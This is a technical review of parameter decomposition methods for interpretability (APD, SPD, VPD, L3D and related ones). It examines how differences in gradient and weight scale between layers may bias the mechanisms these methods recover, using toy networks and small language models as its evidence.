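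The VPD paper by Bushnaq and colleagues replaces these two reconstruction losses with one. At each position in the text, VPD draws a number from 1 to 24 and masks that many of the model's 24 decomposed matrices, chosen at random. Each matrix is masked about 52% of the time, regardless of the size of its weights or gradients.

VPD also normalises the input to its importance network, dividing each of the 24 activation vectors by its root mean square before joining them into one vector of 27,648 numbers. The activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13), so a layer with large activations cannot dominate the input. This removes direct information about how long each activation vector was, although the network may be able to recover it from the other layers.

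VPD uses another normalisation only to make subcomponents comparable when researchers inspect them. It multiplies $V_c \cdot a$ by the length of $U_c$. For the earlier subcomponent with $U = (1, 2)$ and $V = (3, 4)$, the activations (1, 0) give $3\sqrt{5}$, or about 6.7, which is the length of the output (3, 6). The result no longer depends on how the subcomponent's size is split between $U$ and $V$. Whether it counts as large still depends on the layer, since an output of length 6.7 is large if typical activations there have length 1 but small if they have length 100.

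VPD's second sparsity coefficient belongs to a loss that penalises subcomponents for being important too often. Without this loss, one rank-one matrix could carry two unrelated mechanisms with no added penalty. With the published settings and a batch of 32,768 positions, a subcomponent that is important at every position is penalised about 2.4 times as much per use as one that is important at one position in a thousand. The difference depends on frequency, not on gradients or weights, but it still means a heavier penalty for a layer whose mechanisms are always active.

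### The leftover weights in VPD

VPD's subcomponents do not have to sum exactly to the target weights. For each matrix, the method defines an extra component, called a Delta-component, as whatever the subcomponents leave out:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top.$$

Every Delta-component has a causal importance of zero by definition, so the random and adversarial masks can remove all or part of it, and the output should not change. In the network with weights 20 and 0.3, suppose the subcomponents for the second weight add up to 0.27. The Delta-component is then 0.03. Its square is only 0.0009, but ablating it changes the output by 0.6, which raises the reconstruction loss. SPD also has some protection against small weight errors that have large effects on the output, because its masked network always omits the missing weights. VPD tests the network both with and without them.

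A penalty on the mean squared size of the Delta-components remains, and it depends on scale in the same way as the other faithfulness losses. It also gives larger matrices more influence. The language model's MLP matrices contain two-thirds of its decomposed weights, so they account for about two-thirds of the penalty if the average error per weight is similar across matrices.

Bushnaq and colleagues gave this penalty a coefficient of 10 million. At the end of training, its mean squared value was 0.0000024, so it contributed about 24 to a total loss of 24.62. This large share does not by itself mean that the penalty has a large influence on the result, and they report that results are not very sensitive to the coefficient. They advise raising it by factors of ten until the subcomponents alone, with no masking, reproduce the model's output almost perfectly. This is a sensible safeguard against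 differences in scale, because it tests how the leftover weights affect the output rather than how large they are. In their language model, the subcomponents alone have a cross-entropy loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Omitting the leftover weights therefore does little harm on average, although a single figure for the whole model could hide a larger error in one layer.

### What Adam equalises

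All three methods train their components with Adam or its variant AdamW, and VPD also uses Adam in its mask search. Adam divides out the recent size of each gradient, so a parameter with a steady gradient changes by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the gradient's size.

The table shows one step for the rescaled network with a learning rate of 0.001. For simplicity, the trained parameters are the two weights themselves, and the gradients are those of the output.

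| | Weight of 20 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.3 | 20 |
| Change under plain gradient descent | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| The same, as a share of the weight | 0.0015% | 6.7% |
| Change under Adam | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The same, as a share of the weight | 0.005% | 0.33% |
| Effect of Adam's change on the output | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

Adam makes the absolute changes equal, which reduces the gap between the relative changes from a factor of about 4,400 to 67. The layer with the larger gradient still changes the output 67 times as much per step, so a single learning rate can be too small for one layer and too large for another.

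Adam also cannot rebalance the losses. It divides each parameter's total gradient, summed over all the losses, by a single number, so if the Schatten penalty outweighs the faithfulness loss in a layer with small weights, it still does so after the division. Adam does not directly affect APD's attributions, which come from the target network's unscaled gradients. It may still influence which components APD selects, since a component that learns quickly could get a high score early and then receive more training.

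VPD also clips the gradients of $U$ and $V$ to a norm of 0.01. If it clips them all together, as is usual, every gradient shrinks by the same factor. Two gradients with norms of 0.3 and 20 would shrink to 0.00015 and 0.01, and the second would still be about 67 times the first.

How the target networks were trained probably matters more. Training for most of them included weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights towards zero. The squares of 2 and 3 add up to 13, and those of 20 and 0.3 to about 400, so weight decay favours the first network although both compute the same function. A gap as wide as that between 20 and 0.3 is therefore unlikely between neighbouring layers that can be rescaled without changing the function. Weight decay acts gradually, though, and it does not equalise layers that cannot be rescaled against each other in this way.

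### Methods that decompose gradients

Several related methods decompose or group gradients without multiplying them by weights. This multiplication protects APD's scores from rescaling, so methods that omit it are more sensitive to differences in gradient scale.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduced L3D, a parameter decomposition method. L3D looks for directions in the space of all weights such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any given input.

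1. For each input, pick another input at random and use the network's output on it as a reference.
2. Measure how far the network's output is from the reference, and compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights.
3. Convert the gradient into one number per direction, and keep only the largest 10% across the batch.
4. Rebuild the gradient from the directions that remain, and divide the size of the error by the size of the original gradient.
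5. Update the directions to reduce this relative error, and set each to length 1.

The division in step 4 makes the error independent of the gradient's overall size, but the error still depends on the gradient's relative size in each layer. In the two-weight network, the gradient for any reference is proportional to (3, 2) before the rescaling and to (0.3, 20) after it. Leaving out the first layer gives a relative error of 83% in the first case and 1.5% in the second. After the rescaling, L3D's loss would barely penalise leaving out the first layer, although both layers are essential to the output. Dividing by each input's gradient norm would not help, because it would still divide both layers' gradients by the same number.

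Setting the directions to length 1 does not help either and discards information. L3D's directions do not have to sum to the network's weights, so they show which way a mechanism points, up to an arbitrary sign, but not how much of the weights it accounts for.

L3D nevertheless worked well on small networks. In a network that multiplies ten inputs by a fixed matrix, Chrisman and colleagues found one direction per input. The coefficients they read off from these directions closely matched the true ones, up to an overall scale ($r^2 = 0.92$). In a network with four hidden layers that squares five numbers, L3D again found one direction per input, with a relative error of 32%. The quota probably caused much of that error, because it allowed only half a direction per input on average. These results show that L3D can follow a mechanism through several layers, but Chrisman and colleagues did not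 vary the scale of the layers.

The language model decomposition covered only one attention block, so it involved no comparison between blocks. Its relative error was 40%. Errors of this kind combine as squares, so the missing part is 16% of the gradient's squared size. A matrix that contributes less than 16% of the squared size could be missing entirely without pushing the error above 40%.

Matena and Raffel's non-negative per-example Fisher factorisation (2023) starts from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's predicted probabilities are to small changes in its weights. For a single input, each entry is the product of two gradients of the log-probability, averaged over the outputs the model might give. As Bushnaq and colleagues describe it in the SPD paper, the method factorises these matrices into components with non-negative coefficients, so one component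 cannot cancel another.

Multiplying gradients together widens the gap between layers. If two weights have gradients of 0.3 and 20, their diagonal entries in the Fisher matrix are 0.09 and 400, so the ratio between them grows from about 67 to about 4,400. Scaling each input's matrix to a standard size would stop inputs with large gradients from dominating the others, but it would not change this ratio.

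*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2024) clusters gradients to find the separate skills of a language model. It groups inputs with similar loss gradients, on the assumption that they rely on the same skill. As Braun and colleagues note, this sorts the gradients but does not decompose them, so it does not give components that could sum to the weights.

Layer scale can still change the groups. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which ignores their overall lengths. Suppose two inputs have gradients of (3, 2) and (−3, 2) for a pair of weights in different layers. Their cosine is −0.38, so they look dissimilar. If a rescaling makes the first layer's gradients ten times smaller and the second's ten times larger, they become (0.3, 20) and (−0.3, 20). The cosine is then 0.9996, and the two inputs would almost certainly be put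 in the same group, even though the network computes the same function.

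## Which mechanisms the methods recover in experiments

Most tests of APD and SPD use toy networks small enough that researchers know, or have good reason to believe, which mechanisms a decomposition should find. Both methods find most of these mechanisms, and SPD makes fewer mistakes. The errors with a likely explanation come mainly from APD's quota and the freedom of its components. Unequal gradients may have contributed to other errors, but no test isolates their effect.

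### Measuring recovery

Braun and colleagues compare components with known mechanisms using two numbers. They apply them to a matrix $W$ in which each of the $m$ columns is a known mechanism. Write $W_j$ for column $j$ of the matrix and $P_{c,j}$ for column $j$ of component $c$. The similarity is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_c \frac{P_{c,j}\cdot W_j}{\lVert P_{c,j}\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert}.$$

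The cosine measure takes the cosine of the angle between each mechanism and the component closest to it in direction. A value of 1 means every mechanism has a component pointing in exactly the same direction. The length ratio is the length of the best-matching column divided by the length of $W_j$, averaged over all columns, so a value below 1 means the components are too small on average.

The table shows how the two numbers respond to different treatments of one column, (3, 4), which has length 5.

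| Components | Similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One contains (2.7, 3.6) | 1 | 0.9 |
| One contains (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1 |
| Two contain (1.5, 2) each | 1 | 0.5 |
| One contains (3, 4) and another mechanism's column | 1 | 1 |

Splitting a mechanism reduces the length ratio, but merging two mechanisms can leave both numbers perfect. Merging can therefore go undetected in APD, whose components can have any rank. This is much less of a problem for SPD, whose components are rank-one matrices. The columns of such a matrix are all parallel, so they cannot match two mechanisms that point in different directions.

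### Superposition models

The toy model of superposition compresses its input features into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to restore them, using the same matrix both times:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

If only one feature is active, deleting every other feature's column of $W$ barely changes the output, because the interfering signals stay below the ReLU threshold. The known mechanisms are therefore the columns of $W$. With five features and two dimensions, $W$ contains five mechanisms but has rank two, so singular value decomposition would split it into at most two pieces.

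Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same kind of model with SPD. They also built a harder version with an identity matrix $I$ in the middle, $\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I W x + b)$. The network needs all of $I$ for almost any input, so $I$ should count as one full-rank mechanism.

| Network | APD similarity | APD length ratio | SPD similarity | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
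| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, identity | Fails | Fails | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, identity | Fails | Fails | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the plain models, APD finds the right directions, with a similarity of 0.998 (an angle of about four degrees), but its components are 7–11% too short. SPD almost eliminates both errors. For the smallest model, it used five of its 20 available subcomponents and left the rest close to zero. Its results were also consistent across random seeds.

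APD was hard to train on the smallest model. Braun and colleagues suspect that this was because the model's five features interfere strongly in two dimensions. They got their result only after computing the attributions from the network formed by summing the components, instead of from the target network. This change did not help with other networks. The result suggests that the details of the attributions can matter, but it is not evidence about differences between layers, because the model has only one matrix to decompose.

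In the version with an identity matrix, SPD split the identity into two rank-one subcomponents in the smaller network and ten in the larger one. These are the fewest that can add up to it, although SPD had capacity for more. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD fails on these networks but give no figures.

APD's formula suggests one possible reason. When an input has a single active feature, removing that feature's column of $W$ has the same effect as removing the whole identity matrix, since either removal eliminates the signal. However, the network uses $W$ twice and the identity once, so the column scores twice as high. This double counting is harmless in the plain model, but here it puts the identity at a disadvantage.

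A tight quota would make this worse. In the smaller network, each feature is active on 5% of inputs, so an input needs 0.25 columns on average. About 23% of inputs have at least one active feature and so also need the identity, which raises the average to about 0.48 components per input. If a researcher set the quota for the features alone, APD would often leave out the identity, without which the features' columns produce no output. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the cause is double counting, which would remain even if the two matrices had gradients of equal size.

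### A matrix that all features share

The toy model of compressed computation has 100 inputs and a single MLP of 50 neurons, with a residual connection around the MLP. Braun and colleagues trained it to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$. The MLP has an input matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, followed by an output matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, so the model can be used to compare two layers in series.

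To see which neurons serve which feature, Braun and colleagues multiply how strongly a neuron reads from input $i$ by how strongly it writes to output $i$, then compare these products between the target network and the components. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the product unchanged. The comparison is therefore unaffected by such rescaling, so it can't show whether the two weight matrices differ in scale.

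APD found a component for each of the 100 features, using roughly the same neurons as the target network. Braun and colleagues then set input 42 to 1 and ablated a random half of the components, repeating this 10,000 times. The output barely changed when they kept the component for that input. But on ordinary inputs, the errors from these ablations fell into two clusters. Some components also performed part of the calculation for a second feature, so removing one increased the error whenever that feature was active.

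SPD and APD both split $W_{\text{in}}$ by feature. SPD's 100 subcomponents, one for each feature, match the target network more closely than APD's components do. APD also divides $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 parts, roughly one for each feature, but SPD finds 50 subcomponents that are active together whichever feature is present, which amounts to a single mechanism of rank 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that APD failed because $k$ was poorly chosen. The component counts support this view. On average, one feature is active per input, and 63% of inputs have at least one active feature. SPD's solution needs one component for each active feature, plus the shared output matrix whenever any feature is active, or about 1.63 components per input on average. APD's quota was 1.28, so it could not have selected all of these components even with perfect scores.

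The gradients, by contrast, do little to make APD split $W_{\text{out}}$. When one feature is active, the attributions in each matrix add up to the MLP's contribution to the output, so a component containing all of $W_{\text{out}}$ scores about the same as the active feature's part of $W_{\text{in}}$, however different the two matrices' gradients are. Even if the component's score ranks high, the simplicity penalty would still apply to all 50 ranks each time APD selects it.

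When Bushnaq and colleagues set SPD's importance penalty too high, $W_{\text{out}}$ broke into roughly one part per feature, much as it did under APD. SPD has no gradient score, so too much pressure to use few components can cause this error without one.

APD's training also tests only one ablation per input, which removes all the unselected components together. A hundred parts of $W_{\text{out}}$ have to overlap because they read from only 50 neurons, but the overlaps don't affect the output while the other parts are absent. SPD's random masks bring some of those parts back, and the overlaps then introduce errors in the output. This makes a split by feature much harder to maintain in SPD.

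Researchers disagree about what the network computes, which makes it harder to say which decomposition is correct. If a network used each of its 50 neurons for one feature and ignored the other 50 features, its error per feature, divided by the probability that a feature is active, would be about 0.083. The trained network reaches about 0.06, which seemed to show that it computes more ReLU functions than it has neurons.

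*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues, 2025) traces this advantage to a side effect of the design. The network represents its 100 inputs by random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection mixes a little of each input into the other outputs. The MLP can lower its error by correcting some of this mixing, which is easier than computing the extra ReLU functions.

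Bhagat and colleagues replaced the residual connection with an explicit mixing matrix whose strength they could vary. The advantage disappeared without mixing and, when mixing was weak, grew almost in proportion to its strength. When they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it, the error rose to 0.083 or higher. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 dimensions that the mixing matrix favours. The team had not fully worked out how the trained network operates.

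So there is no agreed correct decomposition of this network to compare results with, least of all for $W_{\text{out}}$. Before running SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure whether to expect one mechanism or many in that matrix. They prefer SPD's answer because it reconstructs the network more cleanly and fits theoretical work that was unpublished at the time. These are reasonable grounds, but weaker than a match with a known mechanism would be.

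### Mechanisms spread over several layers

APD, SPD and VPD all favour mechanisms that fit into one layer over equivalent ones that span several. This preference comes from the simplicity penalty in APD and from the importance penalty in SPD and VPD.

Layer preference penalises a mechanism for being spread across layers, whichever layers it occupies and whatever the size of their gradients. It should therefore leave different traces in a decomposition from a bias caused by gradient scale, which would favour particular layers and so would probably cause the same layer to lose parts of its mechanisms repeatedly. Because the components have to add up to the weights, layer preference cannot move a mechanism from one layer to another. It can only make the method more likely to break up the mechanism or drop one of its weaker parts.

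Braun and colleagues tested APD on a version of the compressed computation network with two MLPs of 25 neurons each, where the calculation for each feature uses neurons in both. APD again found components that correspond to single features, and these components spanned both MLPs, so layer preference did not prevent APD from recovering them. APD made more errors than with one MLP, and more of the components carried two features.

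Most of these errors went away when Braun and colleagues limited each component to rank one in each matrix. No component could then carry two complete features, and APD rarely split a feature across components, even with the same quota of 1.28. They still used gradient attributions, which suggests that the errors came mainly from allowing components a higher rank, though the gradients may also have had a smaller effect.

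SPD decomposed both the two-MLP network and a network that computes 102 functions with three MLPs of 17 neurons each. APD struggled with networks of more than two layers because it was so sensitive to its settings. In both networks, Bushnaq and colleagues found one subcomponent per feature in every input matrix. The output matrices again acted as a single mechanism spanning all the MLPs, with rank 50 in one network and 51 in the other. Each SPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so the evidence for a mechanism that spans layers is that subcomponents in different layers become important on the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the subcomponents by eye, which is easy when the expected answer is known.

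Results for these deeper networks varied with the random seed, possibly because some starting points are unfavourable. In the two-MLP network, the neurons' contributions were also consistently a little larger in the subcomponents than in the target network. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know why, but suggest that poor settings may be responsible. The skew did not appear with one MLP or with three, so it does not simply grow with depth. A difference in scale between the two MLPs could be involved, but they do not report the sizes of the gradients or weights in each, so this cannot be checked from their results.

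The clearest test of whether APD assigns weights to the correct components uses a network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. The network takes a number $x$ between 0 and 5 and four control bits. Each bit switches on one function of $x$, made up of a cosine wave, a sine wave and a constant with randomly chosen coefficients. The network outputs the sum of the active functions. Ten neurons, usually spread across both of the network's MLPs, approximate each function with straight-line segments. No neuron serves two functions, so the correct component for every weight is known.

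APD reproduced the four functions almost perfectly, and most of the weights in each component belonged to one function. But some components had non-zero weights where the target network has zeros. In two cases, a function's output weights from one MLP ended up in other functions' components. Braun and colleagues chose this example from many runs, and small changes in the settings led to very different results.

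They offer two tentative explanations for the misplaced output weights. APD may have particular trouble with networks that were not trained, or the simplicity penalty may penalize weights that are alone in a layer too heavily, which would be a form of layer preference. One misplaced set came from the first MLP and the other from the second, which fits the second explanation better than a bias towards one particular layer, but two errors in a selected run are very little evidence.

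Differences in scale between layers may also have affected the result in this network. Its weights were written by hand, so they were not subject to weight decay, which discourages large imbalances between layers. Unequal weights could have distorted the faithfulness and simplicity losses even if the attributions were correct. Braun and colleagues did not test this.

### Language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs Smith) applies SPD to a transformer with two attention layers of one head each. The network is trained on sequences in which a special token appears twice, the second time at the end, and has to predict the token that followed the first appearance. The first layer marks that token as following the special token, and the second layer uses the mark to locate the token and copy it to the final position. This two-step circuit, called an induction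 head, is the only way for the network to solve the task.

SPD recovered both steps. The table shows how many subcomponents SPD used in each of the query, key and value matrices. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies.

| Layer | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The second layer uses 13 subcomponents and the first uses three. Christensen and Riggs Smith give a plausible explanation that does not involve gradients. The second layer's value matrix has to transmit which of 128 possible tokens to predict, and a single direction cannot clearly distinguish that many tokens. The other matrices have simpler functions, such as marking one position.

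SPD was also tested on part of GPT-2-small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. The VPD paper describes this as a decomposition of one layer, but the training losses mask random subsets of several decomposed layers. SPD marked 96 subcomponents as active in total. Three of them, in the MLP of the first layer, responded only to the athletes' names. Removing the directions for one athlete's name from the original model made it much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on its prediction for the other athlete.

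Earlier research had placed such facts nearer the middle of the model. A method biased towards early layers could produce this kind of result, but so could a model that starts to retrieve the fact in its first layer. The edits cannot show which explanation is correct because, as Christensen and Riggs Smith point out, later work showed that one can edit a fact where the network does not store it.

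Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a much larger model, their four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This model's true mechanisms are unknown, so similarity and length ratio cannot be calculated. The evidence comes from how well the subcomponents reproduce the model's behaviour and from whether individual ones have a recognisable function.

Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the model's cross-entropy loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had passed after 12% of its training compute. The selected subcomponents therefore capture a good deal of what the model does but miss much of its later improvement.

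The gap is larger under adversarial masks. The KL divergence from the original model rises from 0.83 after 20 steps of the search for masks to 25.3 after 160. These figures cover the whole model, so they do not show whether the damaging ablations are concentrated in one layer. Restricting the search to one layer at a time could show this.

Some individual results are more convincing. In the second layer, one query subcomponent is important at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8%. Together, across several attention heads, they direct attention to the tokens just before the current one. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any other query subcomponent in that layer changed average attention very little. VPD can therefore recover a mechanism that spans multiple heads, although this one stays within a single layer.

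### Uneven counts across layers

The number of subcomponents VPD uses varies widely between layers. Each layer had 9,728 available. In the table, a subcomponent is live if its average importance is above one in a million, and active at a position if its importance there is above zero.

| Layer | Live | Active per position | Active as a share of live |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
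| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

Nobody knows how many subcomponents each layer should have, so the counts alone do not show that VPD misses mechanisms in the second layer because the gradients there are too small or too large. In toy networks where the right numbers are known or at least well understood, they are often unequal. The larger superposition model with an identity matrix needs 40 subcomponents in one matrix and 10 in the other, and the induction model's layers use 3 and 13.

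A layer with few live subcomponents can still do important work. The two subcomponents that attend to recent tokens are in the second layer, and they are active almost everywhere. A layer that relies heavily on a few general-purpose mechanisms will have fewer live subcomponents than one that stores thousands of specialised ones.

The first layer has nearly twice as many live subcomponents as the third but slightly fewer active ones per position, so the two counts rank the layers differently. If a layer's gradients simply made all of its subcomponents look less important, both counts should fall. Only a more complicated bias would explain the pattern in the table. The pattern could equally reflect a first layer with many specialised mechanisms, each needed for only a few tokens.

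The counts do not seem to depend on how many subcomponents VPD is given. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original capacity, and the number of subcomponents that activated at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This definition of a live subcomponent differs from the one used in the table, so the totals are not comparable. The number of transcoder features, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to capacity. This is good evidence that VPD does not keep splitting mechanisms when it has more capacity. But all the runs decomposed the same model with the same gradients, so a bias caused by those gradients could have affected them all in the same way.

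Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that something went wrong in the second layer, so the low count there may be partly an error. Testing whether scale is responsible would require changing only the scale. In the toy network with one MLP, for example, one could multiply $W_{\text{in}}$ by ten, divide $W_{\text{out}}$ by ten and run the decomposition again with the same settings and several random seeds. The network would compute the same function, so a consistent change in the recovered mechanisms would have to come from scale. None of the experiments described here does this. They compare networks that differ in depth, width and task, usually with different loss coefficients, so the effect of gradient scale can't be separated from the effects of these other differences.
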